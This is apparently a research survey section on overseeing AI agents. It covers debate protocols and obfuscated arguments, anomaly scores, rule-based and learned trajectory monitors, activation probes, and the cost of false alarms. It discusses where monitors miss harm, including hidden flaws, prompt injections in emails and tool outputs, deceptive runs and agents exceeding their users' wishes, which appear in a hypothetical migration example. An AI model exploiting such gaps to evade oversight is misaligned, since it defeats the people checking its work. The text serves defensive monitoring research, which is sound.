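An attacker that can check every step will find the flaw, because the defender has left no step to be expanded later. The judge's workload stays the same however long the reasoning is. Where people might disagree about a step, the defender states the probability that a person would agree with it. In the paper's example, a model reviewing research on caffeine and learning leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of people would call the study clearly flawed. If the attacker objects, human raters look at the study, and the defender wins if roughly three quarters of them call it clearly flawed.

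This works only if the models can predict human judgments accurately and the final answer isn't too sensitive to those judgments. The proof measures this sensitivity with a number $K$. When the probabilities behind the human judgments shift slightly, the probability of the final answer can shift by at most $K$ times as much. The number of judgments needed grows with $K^2$, and in the worst case $K$ is as large as the number of steps, so the judge saves no work. The reasoning must also be short enough to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a calculation can be short for an AI but impossibly long in a form that people can judge.

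Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to splitting claims, so that nobody has to write out everything. A prover defends the claim. Its opponent, the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw and only says how likely each piece is to be true:

1. The prover states its claim, and the estimator gives a probability that it is true.
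2. The prover splits the claim into pieces, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. The prover picks a piece whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether the number is too high or too low.
4. They split that piece in the same way. If the estimator's new probabilities don't fit its old one, the prover gains points for having called the direction correctly and loses points for having called it wrongly.
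5. After a set number of rounds, a person judges the last piece, and the prover scores in the same way against that verdict.

Suppose the prover hides one flaw among 1,000 pieces by splitting its claim into ten, three times over, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows where the flaw is. The estimator gives each piece a 1 in 10 chance of being false in the first round, 1 in 100 in the second and 1 in 1,000 in the third. Whichever pieces the prover picks, the last one is almost certainly true, but the estimator has already rated it that way, so the prover gains almost nothing. The estimator can therefore reject the main claim without finding the flaw.

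But an estimator could also spread small doubts over a correct argument. An honest prover is only sure to win if its argument is stable, which the paper defines with a number $\rho$. If each piece has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of the studies find this has a $\rho$ of 4. A claim that needs every one of 20 pieces to be true has a $\rho$ of 20. A prover with only unstable arguments loses even if it is right, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting work.

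The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. An early version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, an error that has since been corrected. Barnes was impressed by the technical work but said it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and called the paper's title "a bit misleading".

Li and colleagues, who all worked on the corrected version too, replaced the average guarantee with one that covers every question. In their protocol, the attacker can win by showing that the defender's split is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise it picks a piece at random, with odds that depend on how the pieces combine. Suppose the defender says that two thirds of the papers in a field support an assumption, when no more than half do. At least a sixth of all the papers must then be misreported, so checking a random paper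 from those listed as supporting it exposes the lie at least one time in four. If the defender instead claims 50 papers out of 99, a single misreported paper could overturn the majority, and the attacker would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

They also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only ask human judges questions and has no other information about how they decide. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) found a similar limit with a different method in *How to Avoid Debate*. They doubt that two debaters will be equally capable or that one will be truthful, so they use a single model with no opponent. Spot checks are enough if the result still holds when a small share of the answers are wrong, but the checker has to check every answer if the result depends on all of them.

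A set of certificates is about as sensitive as a claim can be, because the migration succeeds only if all 20 subgoals do. That makes $\rho$ 20, and checking a few certificates can't replace checking all of them. If each subgoal also needed all of its 100 steps to be right, $\rho$ would be 2,000, which is every step in the record. Chen and colleagues suggest redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer. The engineer can apply this within a subgoal by testing the customer table in three different ways. This makes a wrong verdict less likely, but the migration still fails if any subgoal is unmet.

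There is little evidence yet on how these protocols work in practice. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe their experiment as the first full test of prover-estimator debate. They trained two copies of a small Llama model to debate questions about long reading passages, with larger AI models standing in for the human judge. The debates consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative exchanges.

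Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what a model can learn in training, and they argue that small scale isn't the only cause. Showing that would take larger models, since theirs had about a billion parameters and the untrained estimator sometimes failed to output a valid probability. They also trained the estimator to match the judge's verdicts, whereas in the theory it gains whatever the prover loses. The result is a good reason not to assume that the theorem will work in practice, but it is weak evidence about current models.

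Ordinary debate has done better in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which compared it with consultancy, where a single model advises the judge, on code, logic and maths. Debate helped once the judge was capable enough, for example when Claude Opus 4.6 debated in front of Opus 4.5. The study did not test for obfuscated arguments.

### From arguments to records of actions

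A trajectory suits doubly-efficient debate better than most arguments do, because the agent has already written out its steps. A second model can read all 2,000 steps of the database job and name the one it objects to, and the engineer checks that step. But the theory assumes that the engineer, as judge, can check a step by looking only at the few earlier steps it depends on. To catch the exposed customer table, the second model would have to notice the connection between steps 310 and 900 and point to both.

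Obfuscation is also less of a threat when a program can do the checking. The 2% chance of finding the flaw applies when a person does each check and has time for only 20. A query can compare all 250,000 customers without sampling. The problem is likely to be worst where the agent's work consists of judgments, such as which incomplete records to drop, which statistics to report, or whether a code change that passes its tests is wise. A data analysis with 300 such choices is more like the physics arguments than like copying a table. An agent's honest mistakes aren't chosen to be hard to find, though training an agent against a checker could favour the mistakes that the checker misses.

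Li and colleagues call a split valid if correct answers to the pieces give the correct answer to the whole, and they assume that people can easily verify this. That assumption is built into these protocols and is the main obstacle, because it fails for the blank marketing column, the stopped invoices and the two files in the shared folder. Debate might still help if the attacker is allowed to object to something that nobody claimed, much as Barnes and Christiano let debaters dispute what a set of claims implied. But the attacker has to notice the problem first, and the theorems give no estimate of how often it would.

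A guarantee that holds on average over many nights is also little comfort on the night when the agent wrongly deletes the old database.

The stopped invoicing program would probably be the hardest of these failures to catch through certificates or debates about them, because nobody defending a subgoal has a reason to mention it. But a monitor that looks for unusual steps might flag it, since migrations don't usually leave invoicing turned off.

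## How does a system decide which parts of a run are unusual?

A monitor that looks for unusual steps needs a way to measure how unusual each one is. An anomaly score is a number $a(x)$ that rises as a step, a stretch of steps or a whole run becomes less like what the monitor expects. The monitor flags $x$ when $a(x) \ge \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the threshold. A very simple score depends on $p(x)$, the share of steps in earlier runs that were of the same kind:

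$$a(x) = -\log_2 p(x)$$

If one in four steps of past migrations copied a batch of records, copying a batch scores 2. If one in 1,024 steps changed who can read a folder, that change scores 10. With a threshold of 8, the monitor doesn't flag the copying but does flag step 900, where the agent widened a folder's permissions.

The engineer can choose the threshold by feel or calculate it from runs that went well. Suppose she has the records of 99 good nights. She takes the highest score from each night, sorts these scores from low to high, and sets the threshold just above the 90th. Another good night then has at most a 10% chance of raising an alarm, provided it resembles the old ones. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds this way for a monitor of unfinished runs. On a customer-service benchmark, between 10.8% and 13.1% of good runs raised an alarm, slightly above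 the 10% target.

### Unusual steps and harmful steps

An anomaly score measures how rare something is, which is a different question from whether it does damage. The database job has examples of all four combinations:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual | The agent copies the orders in reverse because one file is locked | The agent lets the whole company read the customer folder |
| Usual | The agent copies the next batch of orders | The agent reads the dates in the American order, as it does every night |

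The monitor can flag unusual steps, but someone then has to tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones. It can't pick out harmful steps that are routine. If the agent has misread the dates on every previous night of a migration, for example, the misreading would count as normal. Lowering the threshold enough to catch it doesn't help, because that would also flag all the harmless routine steps.

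Huang and colleagues checked 265 runs in which an agent had successfully handled a retail customer's request, and found that 21 had broken at least one of five rules, such as sending a refund only to an allowed account. A monitor that learned what is normal from successful runs would treat all 21 as good examples, so someone has to write down the rules to catch these violations.

### Rules and graphs

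Written rules can also define what counts as unusual. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* with LivePlan, a system that monitors agents as they fix software bugs.

LivePlan turns the run into two simpler records. One is a graph in which each distinct action is a node and arrows show their order. If the agent opens a file it has already read, an arrow leads back to an existing node, and if it keeps repeating the same few actions, the arrows form a loop. The other record is a sequence of phases: finding the bug, reproducing it, changing the code, and testing the change. LivePlan uses ten rules to detect patterns in these records. For example, a rule fires if the agent tries to submit a change without a testing phase, or spends more than seven steps in a row on one phase. The team chose seven because the longest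 stretch in one phase averaged 5.64 steps in successful runs and 7.61 in failed ones, a fairly small difference.

LivePlan runs the check after the agent proposes an action and before the agent carries it out. Five of the patterns, such as submitting untested code or repeating steps in a loop, are serious enough for LivePlan to refuse the action. For the other five, such as a long search for the bug, it lets the agent continue. In both cases it adds advice, often written by a stronger model, to the agent's instructions. After five refusals in a row, it lets the action through so that the agent doesn't get stuck.

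This works well for steering. Across three models and two sets of real bugs, LivePlan raised the success rate by 5.0 to 15.2 percentage points. With DeepSeek-V3 on the harder set, success rose from 21.8% to 34.1%, compared with 28.8% when the stronger model gave advice every five steps. With LivePlan, the agents fixed 244 bugs that they had failed to fix without it, and in all of those runs LivePlan first stepped in during the first third. The agents also failed on 37 bugs that they had fixed without LivePlan, although some of the changes in both directions come from chance.

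The same rules would be a poor way to choose what a person should review, because an unneeded flag wastes the reviewer's time, while unneeded advice costs only a few cents. On the easier set, 78% of ordinary runs showed at least one of the ten patterns, while the three models fixed half of the bugs on average. At least 28% of the runs must therefore have triggered a rule and succeeded anyway.

Rules like these could catch the stopped invoicing program in the database job. A rule could search the graph for any program that the agent stops and no later action restarts, without mentioning invoices. But somebody has to think of that pattern first. The change to the folder's permissions would be harder to catch, because in the graph it would be one more node with an ordinary arrow on either side.

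### Learning what normal runs look like

Instead of writing rules, the engineer can have a program learn what many good runs have in common. Advani (2026) found in *Trajectory Guard* that the obvious way to do this works badly.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Suppose a program computes an embedding $e_i$ for each step and describes the whole run by the average:

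$$\bar{e} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

One bad step in a run of $n$ steps moves the average by only $1/n$ of the distance between that step and the correct one. In a run of 2,000 steps, that change is too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between nights. The average also doesn't depend on the order of the steps, so a run that copies the old database and then deletes it has the same average as a run that deletes it before copying it.

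Advani tried three standard anomaly detectors on such averages and measured their F1 scores, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is detection rate:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The best of the three detectors scored 0.69, and the other two scored 0.55 and 0.53. The test had 836 bad runs and 1,000 good ones, so a monitor that flagged every run would have scored about 0.63, higher than the two weaker detectors.

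Advani's own model, Trajectory Guard, uses a recurrent network that processes a run one step at a time and keeps a running summary of 128 numbers. A second network rebuilds the sequence of steps from that summary. Both networks were trained only on good runs, so they make larger errors when rebuilding unusual sequences, and the size of the error measures how unusual a run is. The model also learns to match each run to its task, so it can detect a sensible plan for the wrong task. Matching alone gave an F1 score of 0.82, rebuilding alone gave 0.75, and the two together gave 0.92.

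A check takes 32 milliseconds, which is at least 17 times faster than asking a language model, so a system could run one before every action and stop the agent if the score is too high. However, the score covers the whole sequence, so a person reviewing a flagged run can't tell from it which steps are unusual.

Length is a more serious problem. The F1 score was 0.96 for runs of two to five steps and 0.87 for runs of 11 or more, which Advani attributes to the fixed size of the summary. A summary of 128 numbers seems unlikely to capture a night of 2,000 steps, so the engineer would probably have to check one subgoal at a time, and even those average 100 steps. Trajectory Guard also flagged 86% and 92% of the runs in two outside collections of real failures. Neither collection contained any good runs, so these figures don't show how many false alarms it would raise on the same kind of work.

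### Learning from planted errors

A detector can also learn from examples of bad runs, if somebody can supply enough of them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, made their own. They define the detector's task as a function

$$f : T \rightarrow (c, l)$$

where $T$ is the trajectory, $c$ is a verdict of normal or anomalous, and $l$ is the first wrong step, which stays empty if the run is normal. A run can be anomalous in three ways:

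- The agent fails at the task, through bad reasoning or a wrong action.
- The agent succeeds but wastes steps, for instance by going in circles.
- The agent carries on when it should have stopped, because the task is impossible or already finished.

To build the TrajBench dataset, the team started with 37,625 example runs in areas such as maths, programming and web browsing, and kept the 34,436 that a model judged sound. They picked a step in each run, usually near the middle, and planted an error there. A strong language model then wrote the rest of the run as though the error had happened. Because the team chose the step, nobody had to read the run to label the error. This produced 31,742 bad runs, and pairing each with its original gave 63,484 samples, half of them good. People who checked 500 samples agreed with the labelled error type in 96.2% of cases and with its position in 94.5%.

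The detector, TrajAD, is a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained further on these samples. It reached an F1 score of 81.8%, while the best model without this training reached 70.4%. TrajAD also named the right step and described the problem acceptably 53.8% of the time, while each of the others did so less than 10% of the time. Those other models were all open models with only four to eight billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that a frontier model would need this training.

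If a detector identifies the first wrong step, the system can stop the agent, roll it back to the state just before the error, and let it try again. If the database agent goes wrong at step 1,400, it keeps the first 1,399 steps. But a detector that finds the right step about half the time will often send the agent back to the wrong place, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Showing a person the steps around the suspected error is safer, because they can notice if the guess is slightly off.

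The results probably overstate how well TrajAD would work on real runs, for two reasons. First, the errors are artificial. The same process made the bad runs for training and testing, so the detector was tested on the same kinds of mistake it was trained on. It may also have learned to recognise the writing of the model that finished the bad runs, which wouldn't help it find a real agent's mistakes. Second, the good runs are unrealistically clean, because a model had already removed those with muddled reasoning. Real agents try things that fail and go back over earlier steps even when they succeed, as LivePlan's figures show.

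The other reason is the even split between good and bad runs. TrajAD's precision of 83% and detection rate of 82% imply that it flags roughly 17% of good runs. If only one run in 100 were bad, its precision would fall to about 5%, for the same reason that most of the engineer's flags in the first example were false alarms. Trajectory Guard's precision was also measured on a nearly even split, and GPT-5 had planted the errors.

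### Warnings from an unfinished run

PrefixGuard, the monitor that Huang and colleagues built, learns from real failures and tries to predict them before the run ends. After each step $t$ it produces a risk score

$$r_t = P(\text{the run fails within } H \text{ more steps} \mid \text{steps } 1 \text{ to } t)$$

With a warning horizon of $H = 3$, the monitor predicts failure within the next three steps, and with $H = \infty$ it predicts failure at any later point. The monitor learns only from whether each past run succeeded, so nobody has to label the wrong steps. It sorts each step into one of 16 or 32 kinds of event, and a recurrent network updates the estimated risk of failure after each one.

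The team trained and tested the monitor on about 62,000 runs from four benchmarks, with thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% of successful runs. It caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs on average, depending on the benchmark. A longer horizon gives earlier warnings but can miss more failures. On the customer-service benchmark, the monitor with $H = 3$ caught nearly every failed run, with an average of 17% of the run left. With $H = \infty$ it caught 88%, with 55% left. Those runs average 15.5 steps, so the warnings came roughly three and nine steps before the end, respectively. The $H = 3$ version did much worse on a set of web tasks, where it caught 51% of failures with an average of less than 4% of the run left.

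The comparison is also evidence against training a detector only on successful runs. DeepLog and LogBERT, two older detectors for computer logs, were trained this way and caught between 8% and 56% of failures. On the web tasks, LogBERT ranked risky moments no better than chance. It seems that failing runs often don't look unusual, at least to detectors of this kind, and that a monitor needs to be trained on some failures to recognise them.

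An alarm gives the engineer time to stop the agent or look at what it is doing. PrefixGuard can also help her by drawing the run as a path through a diagram, usually of 5 to 32 states. In one pair of runs, an agent was helping a customer whose phone could not send picture messages. Both runs began the same way, but in the successful one the agent fixed the network setting, while in the other it kept repeating repairs that left the setting unchanged. PrefixGuard raised an alarm in the failing run at step 13 of 20. Huang and colleagues have not yet tested whether stepping in after an alarm improves the result.

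### How sure the model is

Other monitors use signals from the model that runs the agent. The easiest signal to collect is the model's uncertainty. A system can estimate it by asking the model to state its confidence after each step, looking at the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote, or running the task several times and checking whether the results agree.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested these signals on difficult research questions with five open models. They measured AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a random failed run a higher risk score than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The confidence the model stated at its last step averaged 0.85. But halfway through the run, none of the signals they could compute by then averaged above 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 nine tenths of the way through.

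Agents change direction so often that their early confidence is a poor guide to the final result. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for ambassadors with 70% confidence, then switched to Nobel laureates, and its confidence had fallen to 55% when it combined the two searches and found the right man. On the benchmark this question comes from, agents changed direction at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times on average. The team therefore recommends letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low, which worked better in their tests than interrupting it. Waiting is reasonable for a research question, but it doesn't help the engineer if the agent has already deleted the old database.

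*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review of this research, also criticizes scores that arrive at the last step, because agents often make their mistakes early, confidently and irreversibly. *TRACER* (2026) points out that word probabilities can also stay high while an agent goes in circles or misuses its tools. TRACER therefore also scores repetition, mismatches between actions and their results, and gaps in coordination between the agent and the user. It takes the largest of these numbers as the risk of a step and judges the run by its worst steps, so that averaging doesn't hide them.

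*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared the approaches across five models and found that running the task several times is often the most accurate. But to check one migration this way, the engineer would need several copies of the database and several nights of computing.

### Reading the model's internal state

An activation probe looks at the numbers inside the model as it processes text, called its activations. The probe is usually a very simple classifier. If $h$ is the list of activations at some point in the run, it computes

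$$p = \sigma(u \cdot h + c)$$

where $u$ and $c$ come from training on labelled examples and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability. This costs almost nothing to run, but it requires access to the inside of a model. A company that rents its agent from an AI developer usually can't see the agent's own activations, although it could run an open model over the record and probe that instead.

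Probes can sometimes predict failure early in a run. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used them to stop failing agents in a text-based crafting game and a simulated online shop. In the first round, the probes already predicted failure at least as well as the agent's visible behaviour did in any round. In the best case, stopping agents early cut the text they generated by 60.2%, with a target of keeping 90% of the runs that would have succeeded.

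The tasks here are very different from those behind the finding about early confidence, which this result seems to contradict. More than a third of the runs in Ruan and colleagues' data ended within two rounds, so the first round could be half the run. Their models were also small, at most about seven billion parameters. These results don't show that a probe at step 50 could predict how a 2,000-step migration will end.

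Repeated checks also increase the chance of stopping a good run, because the run has to pass all of them. Ruan and colleagues point out that if two checks each let 98% of good runs continue, 98% will pass both if the checks stop the same runs, and 96% if they stop different ones. Their system makes at most six checks and sets the thresholds together. If a monitor made 2,000 independent checks and each wrongly stopped one good run in 1,000, only 14% of good runs would reach the end.

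Other probes detect harm directly. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, give the example of an agent that pays an invoice it was only supposed to review. The amount and recipient are correct, so nothing in the message looks dangerous. They tested guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe, on pairs of runs with identical messages and actions that differed only in the description of the tool the agent used. The guard models' verdicts were no better than chance at identifying the unsafe run, but a simple readout of their activations identified it up to 94% of the time. A probe can therefore detect information that the model does not use in its answer. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) reports that probes can also predict deceptive behaviour before it becomes visible. In its experiments, changing the activations directly turned 56% of a selected set of deceptive runs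 into honest ones.

It is easy to misjudge what a probe has learned, though. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, studied agents that come across text from an attacker, such as an email with hidden instructions. Seeing such text is unusual, but it only leads to harm if the agent obeys it. Sinha trained a probe in the usual way, to separate unsafe runs from all others, and it mostly learned to detect the unusual situation. The probe perfectly separated attacked agents that stayed safe from agents that were never attacked, with an AUROC of 1.00, but its AUROC was only 0.63 when separating attacked agents that obeyed from those that didn't.

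Sinha then trained a new probe on attacked agents only, so that the attack was no longer a clue. It predicted the harmful action up to two steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.85. A simple classifier that counted words in the visible text did just as well, so in this test the improvement came from choosing better training examples, not from looking inside the model. Similarly, in the database job, a probe trained to distinguish nights with a permissions problem from quiet nights may learn only to recognise eventful nights.

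### New tasks and new agents

All the learned detectors do best on work similar to their training data, though TrajAD seems to be an exception. When trained without any tasks set in simulated physical environments, it had an F1 score of 83.1% on those tasks, almost the same as the 83.8% it had when trained on them. However, it correctly located the error only 38.3% of the time, down from 52.5%. Only the setting was new in this test, because the planted errors came from the same process as those in training.

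In a harder test, Jiao and Anderson left out one entire benchmark at a time, which changes the source of the runs and the labels as well as the tasks. Their best detector's average F1 score fell from 86.2% to 65.7%, only slightly above the best existing guard model's 61.1%. This is probably a better guide to how a detector will perform when a company buys it and uses it on its own agents. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which tested probes for spotting requests to misuse a model for cyberattacks, also found that changes in the data remain difficult to handle, both for probes and for language models doing the same job.

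Huang and colleagues say that PrefixGuard's performance on unseen tasks and agents has not been measured. Every task in its test also appeared in its training data, and one benchmark had 34,397 runs of only 89 tasks, so the monitor may partly have learned which tasks usually fail. LivePlan needs no training and helped all three of the models it monitored, but its rules assume that the agent is fixing bugs.

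The threshold has to be reset when the agent changes, even if the job stays the same. Suppose the company switches to a newer model that writes one long script where the old one ran 50 short commands. Every night's run now looks unusual, so the old threshold is useless. The engineer can retrain the monitor on the new agent's first few weeks, but the monitor will then treat any bad habit the agent has in those weeks as normal. She also needs enough good runs to set the new threshold. Ruan and colleagues calculate that it takes at least 299 successful runs to show with 95% confidence that a monitor flags no more than 1% of good runs. At one migration a night, that is about ten months.

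## How many alarms can reviewers afford?

A monitor's threshold determines how much people have to read. Suppose the engineer's company starts selling its migration agent and runs 100,000 jobs a day, ten of them bad. With a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, its monitor flags nine of the bad runs and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each flagged run, the company has to pay 21 people to read all day to find those nine bad runs.

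### When bad runs are rare

Call the base rate $\pi$, the detection rate $D$ and the false positive rate $F$. Out of $N$ runs, the monitor flags $\pi D N$ bad ones and $(1-\pi) F N$ harmless ones. The $N$ cancels, which leaves

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.9}{0.0001 \times 0.9 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.9\%$$

Catching all ten bad runs instead of nine would raise precision only to 1.0%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to about 8%. For half of the flags to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

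Published precision figures often come from tests in which bad runs are common. The detector in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) had a precision of 97% to 99%, but 87% of the runs in its test had failed. With the threshold set to flag 10% of good runs, it caught 63% of the failures. At those rates, its precision would be 25% if one run in 20 failed, and 6% if one in 100 did. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) instead calculates each monitor's precision at a base rate closer to real use.

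*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids F1 for the same reason and reports how much misuse a monitor catches while flagging at most 10% of harmless runs. Some monitors couldn't meet that limit. One caught 96% of the runs in which a user had split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, but when the harmful instruction came from a tool's output, no threshold brought its false positive rate below 63%. In that test's harmless runs, the agent had seen the instruction and refused it, so the monitor seems to have reacted to the instruction rather than to what the agent did. Even a monitor that met the 10% limit could raise 10,000 false flags a day in the example.

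A false positive rate also depends on which harmless cases the monitor sees. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model used as a monitor, wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding requests but 14% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. A company whose agents do security work should expect a false positive rate far above the headline figure.

### A false alarm somewhere in 2,000 steps

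So far the monitor has given one verdict per run. If it checks every step with a false positive rate of $f$, and its errors are independent, the chance that a harmless run of $n$ steps gets at least one flag is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

With $f = 0.1\%$ and $n = 2{,}000$, this comes to 86%, which matches the earlier example where only 14% of good runs got through 2,000 checks. For the company, it means about 86,000 false alarms a day. In practice false alarms cluster, because an odd but harmless job may set off 50 alarms while an ordinary one sets off none. Clustering lowers the number of flagged runs, but not necessarily by enough.

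Good calibration at each step doesn't solve this. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that accurate probabilities for the steps don't give an accurate probability for the whole run, because each step builds on the agent's earlier ones. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of being right, the share of runs with no errors could be as high as 95%, if all the errors fall in the same runs, or as low as zero, if every run has exactly one error.

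Scoring whole stretches helps because the monitor makes fewer judgments. If it could judge 100 stretches of 20 steps with the same 0.1% false positive rate, it would flag only 10% of harmless runs. In the Gemini team's results, error rates depended heavily on how a probe combined scores. One probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens (pieces of words) wrongly flagged 82% of harmless inputs averaging more than 900,000 tokens, compared with 1% of short ones. A probe that averaged over the whole input rarely raised false alarms but missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long inputs. The team's chosen probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of the long harmless inputs and missed 3% of the attacks.

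The company can also wait to open a run until two flags fall within 20 steps of each other. If false alarms are independent, it would then open about 4% of harmless runs instead of 86%. But it would miss the exposed customer table, whose three steps were hundreds of steps apart, and it might miss a deletion that takes only one step.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a way around the single-step problem. A monitor checks the riskier actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The agent then looks for a safer way to continue, and a person is alerted only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. The monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, so a session with 2,000 checked actions would have about eight false blocks. If false blocks were independent, fewer than one such session in 1,000 would reach either limit.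 In practice they probably cluster, since an agent may retry something similar, but a false block usually leads to one retry and takes no human time.

The remaining remedy is to correct the threshold for run length. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), which monitors image generators as they work, compares two ways to do this. The first divides the permitted error rate by the number of steps, so flagging at most 1% of harmless 2,000-step runs means limiting the false positive rate at each step to 0.0005%. Setting a separate threshold that strict for each step would take about 200,000 harmless runs. The second sets one threshold for a run's highest score, as the engineer did with her 99 good nights, and 99 harmless runs are again enough for a 1% limit.

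Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, also set their threshold on run maxima, but they first turn the monitor's scores into a running total of evidence. After step $t$, they estimate

$$M_t = \frac{p(\text{scores up to } t \mid \text{the run fails})}{p(\text{scores up to } t \mid \text{the run succeeds})}$$

If this ratio were exact, a successful run would have at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however long it went on. The ratio is estimated from past runs, so it is never exact, and the threshold on run maxima corrects for the error. In a test on questions that draw on several articles, with a limit of 40% false alarms, the method caught 78% of failed runs and flagged 31% of successful ones. Setting a threshold on the raw scores caught 84% of failed runs but flagged 60% of successful ones. Setting it on the maxima of the raw scores flagged only 12% of successful runs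 but caught only 36% of failed ones. The company would need a limit far below 40%, which would catch fewer failures.

### Passing suspects to a costlier check

In a cascade, a cheap check reads everything and passes only what it finds suspicious to a costlier one. Suppose a language model rereads the 1,009 flagged runs with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%:

| | Bad runs | Harmless runs | Precision |
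|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the cheap check | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged by the language model | 8 | 50 | 14% |

Two reviewers could now read everything in one working day. But the bad run that the initial check missed never reaches the language model, and the model wrongly clears about one more bad run.

The table assumes that the two checks make independent errors. *Agentic Security* (2026) calculates that the benefit shrinks as the language model repeats more of the first check's mistakes, and disappears if it repeats them all. If it repeated half of the false alarms, 525 harmless runs would remain flagged instead of 50.

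Anthropic's figures for auto mode are close to those in the table. A model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision on each action, then reasons at length about the ones it stopped. The reasoning cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions, so about 5% of the false alarms remained. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases of the agent overstepping what its user wanted, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

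The cost savings are better established than the accuracy gains. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) sent a language model the cases its probe was least sure of. The combination did better than either one, even when the model on its own did worse than the probe. In the Gemini team's system, the probe clears requests that score below a lower threshold, flags those above a higher one, and leaves the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, but the error bars are wide enough that the accuracy gain may not be real.

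Anthropic uses a similar system to screen conversations with Claude for dangerous requests. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, it needs 40 times less computing than a single large classifier and refuses 0.05% of real traffic. That rate happens to equal the combined false positive rate of the two checks in the table, though conversations are generally much shorter than a night's migration. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the whole system adds about 1% to computing.

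*StepShield* (2026) used fixed rules to settle 74.2% of steps and sent the rest to a language model at $0.0003 each. At that price, having the model judge every step of 100,000 runs a day, each 2,000 steps long, would cost $60,000 a day. Applying the rules first would cut this to about $15,500. The saving barely changed when the share of bad runs rose from 1% to 20%. However, a model that has to reread the earlier record at every step would cost more, and the saving does not measure how many bad steps the rules wrongly cleared.

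A poor first check can make a cascade miss too many cases to be useful. *WebOverlay* (2026), which looks for pop-ups covering web pages, tried running a lightweight detector before its main model. Halving the main model's work meant permanently missing about a third of the pop-ups, so the paper recommends running the main model on every page.

### Checking what nobody flagged

The company knows that its monitor caught nine bad runs, but it can only learn what the monitor missed by having someone read unflagged runs. If a share $p$ of these runs is bad, a random audit of $n$ of them finds nothing with probability $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence that the bad share is no higher than $p$, this has to be at most 5%, which means

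$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If about 300 audited runs are all clean, the bad share of unflagged runs is therefore at most 1%. But 1% of the 99,000 unflagged runs is 990, so a monitor that caught nine bad runs could still have missed as few as one or as many as 990. Its catch rate might be nine out of ten or nine out of 999.

Bringing the limit down to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, or 5,000 hours of reading. Six people could read 300 runs a day between them and reach that number in 100 days, if the agent, the jobs and the monitor stay much the same. If the readers recognise only half of the bad runs they see, they need to read twice as many runs. One bad run among the first 300 would raise the limit from 1% to 1.6%.

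Audits are much better at finding common problems than rare ones. If the agent misreads dates in 5% of runs, a random sample of 59 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one with the error. The company can also audit risky jobs more heavily, as long as it samples at random within each risk group and calculates a separate limit for each group.

### Where to set the threshold

A precision of 0.9% may still be worth paying for. Let $H$ be the harm from a bad run that nobody catches and $r$ the cost of reviewing one flagged run. If reviewers recognise every bad run they see, in time to prevent the harm, a threshold $\gamma$ costs

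$$C(\gamma) = N\big[\pi\,(1 - D)\,H + (\pi D + (1-\pi)F)\,r\big]$$

where $D$ and $F$ both rise as the threshold falls. The best threshold is the one that makes this sum smallest.

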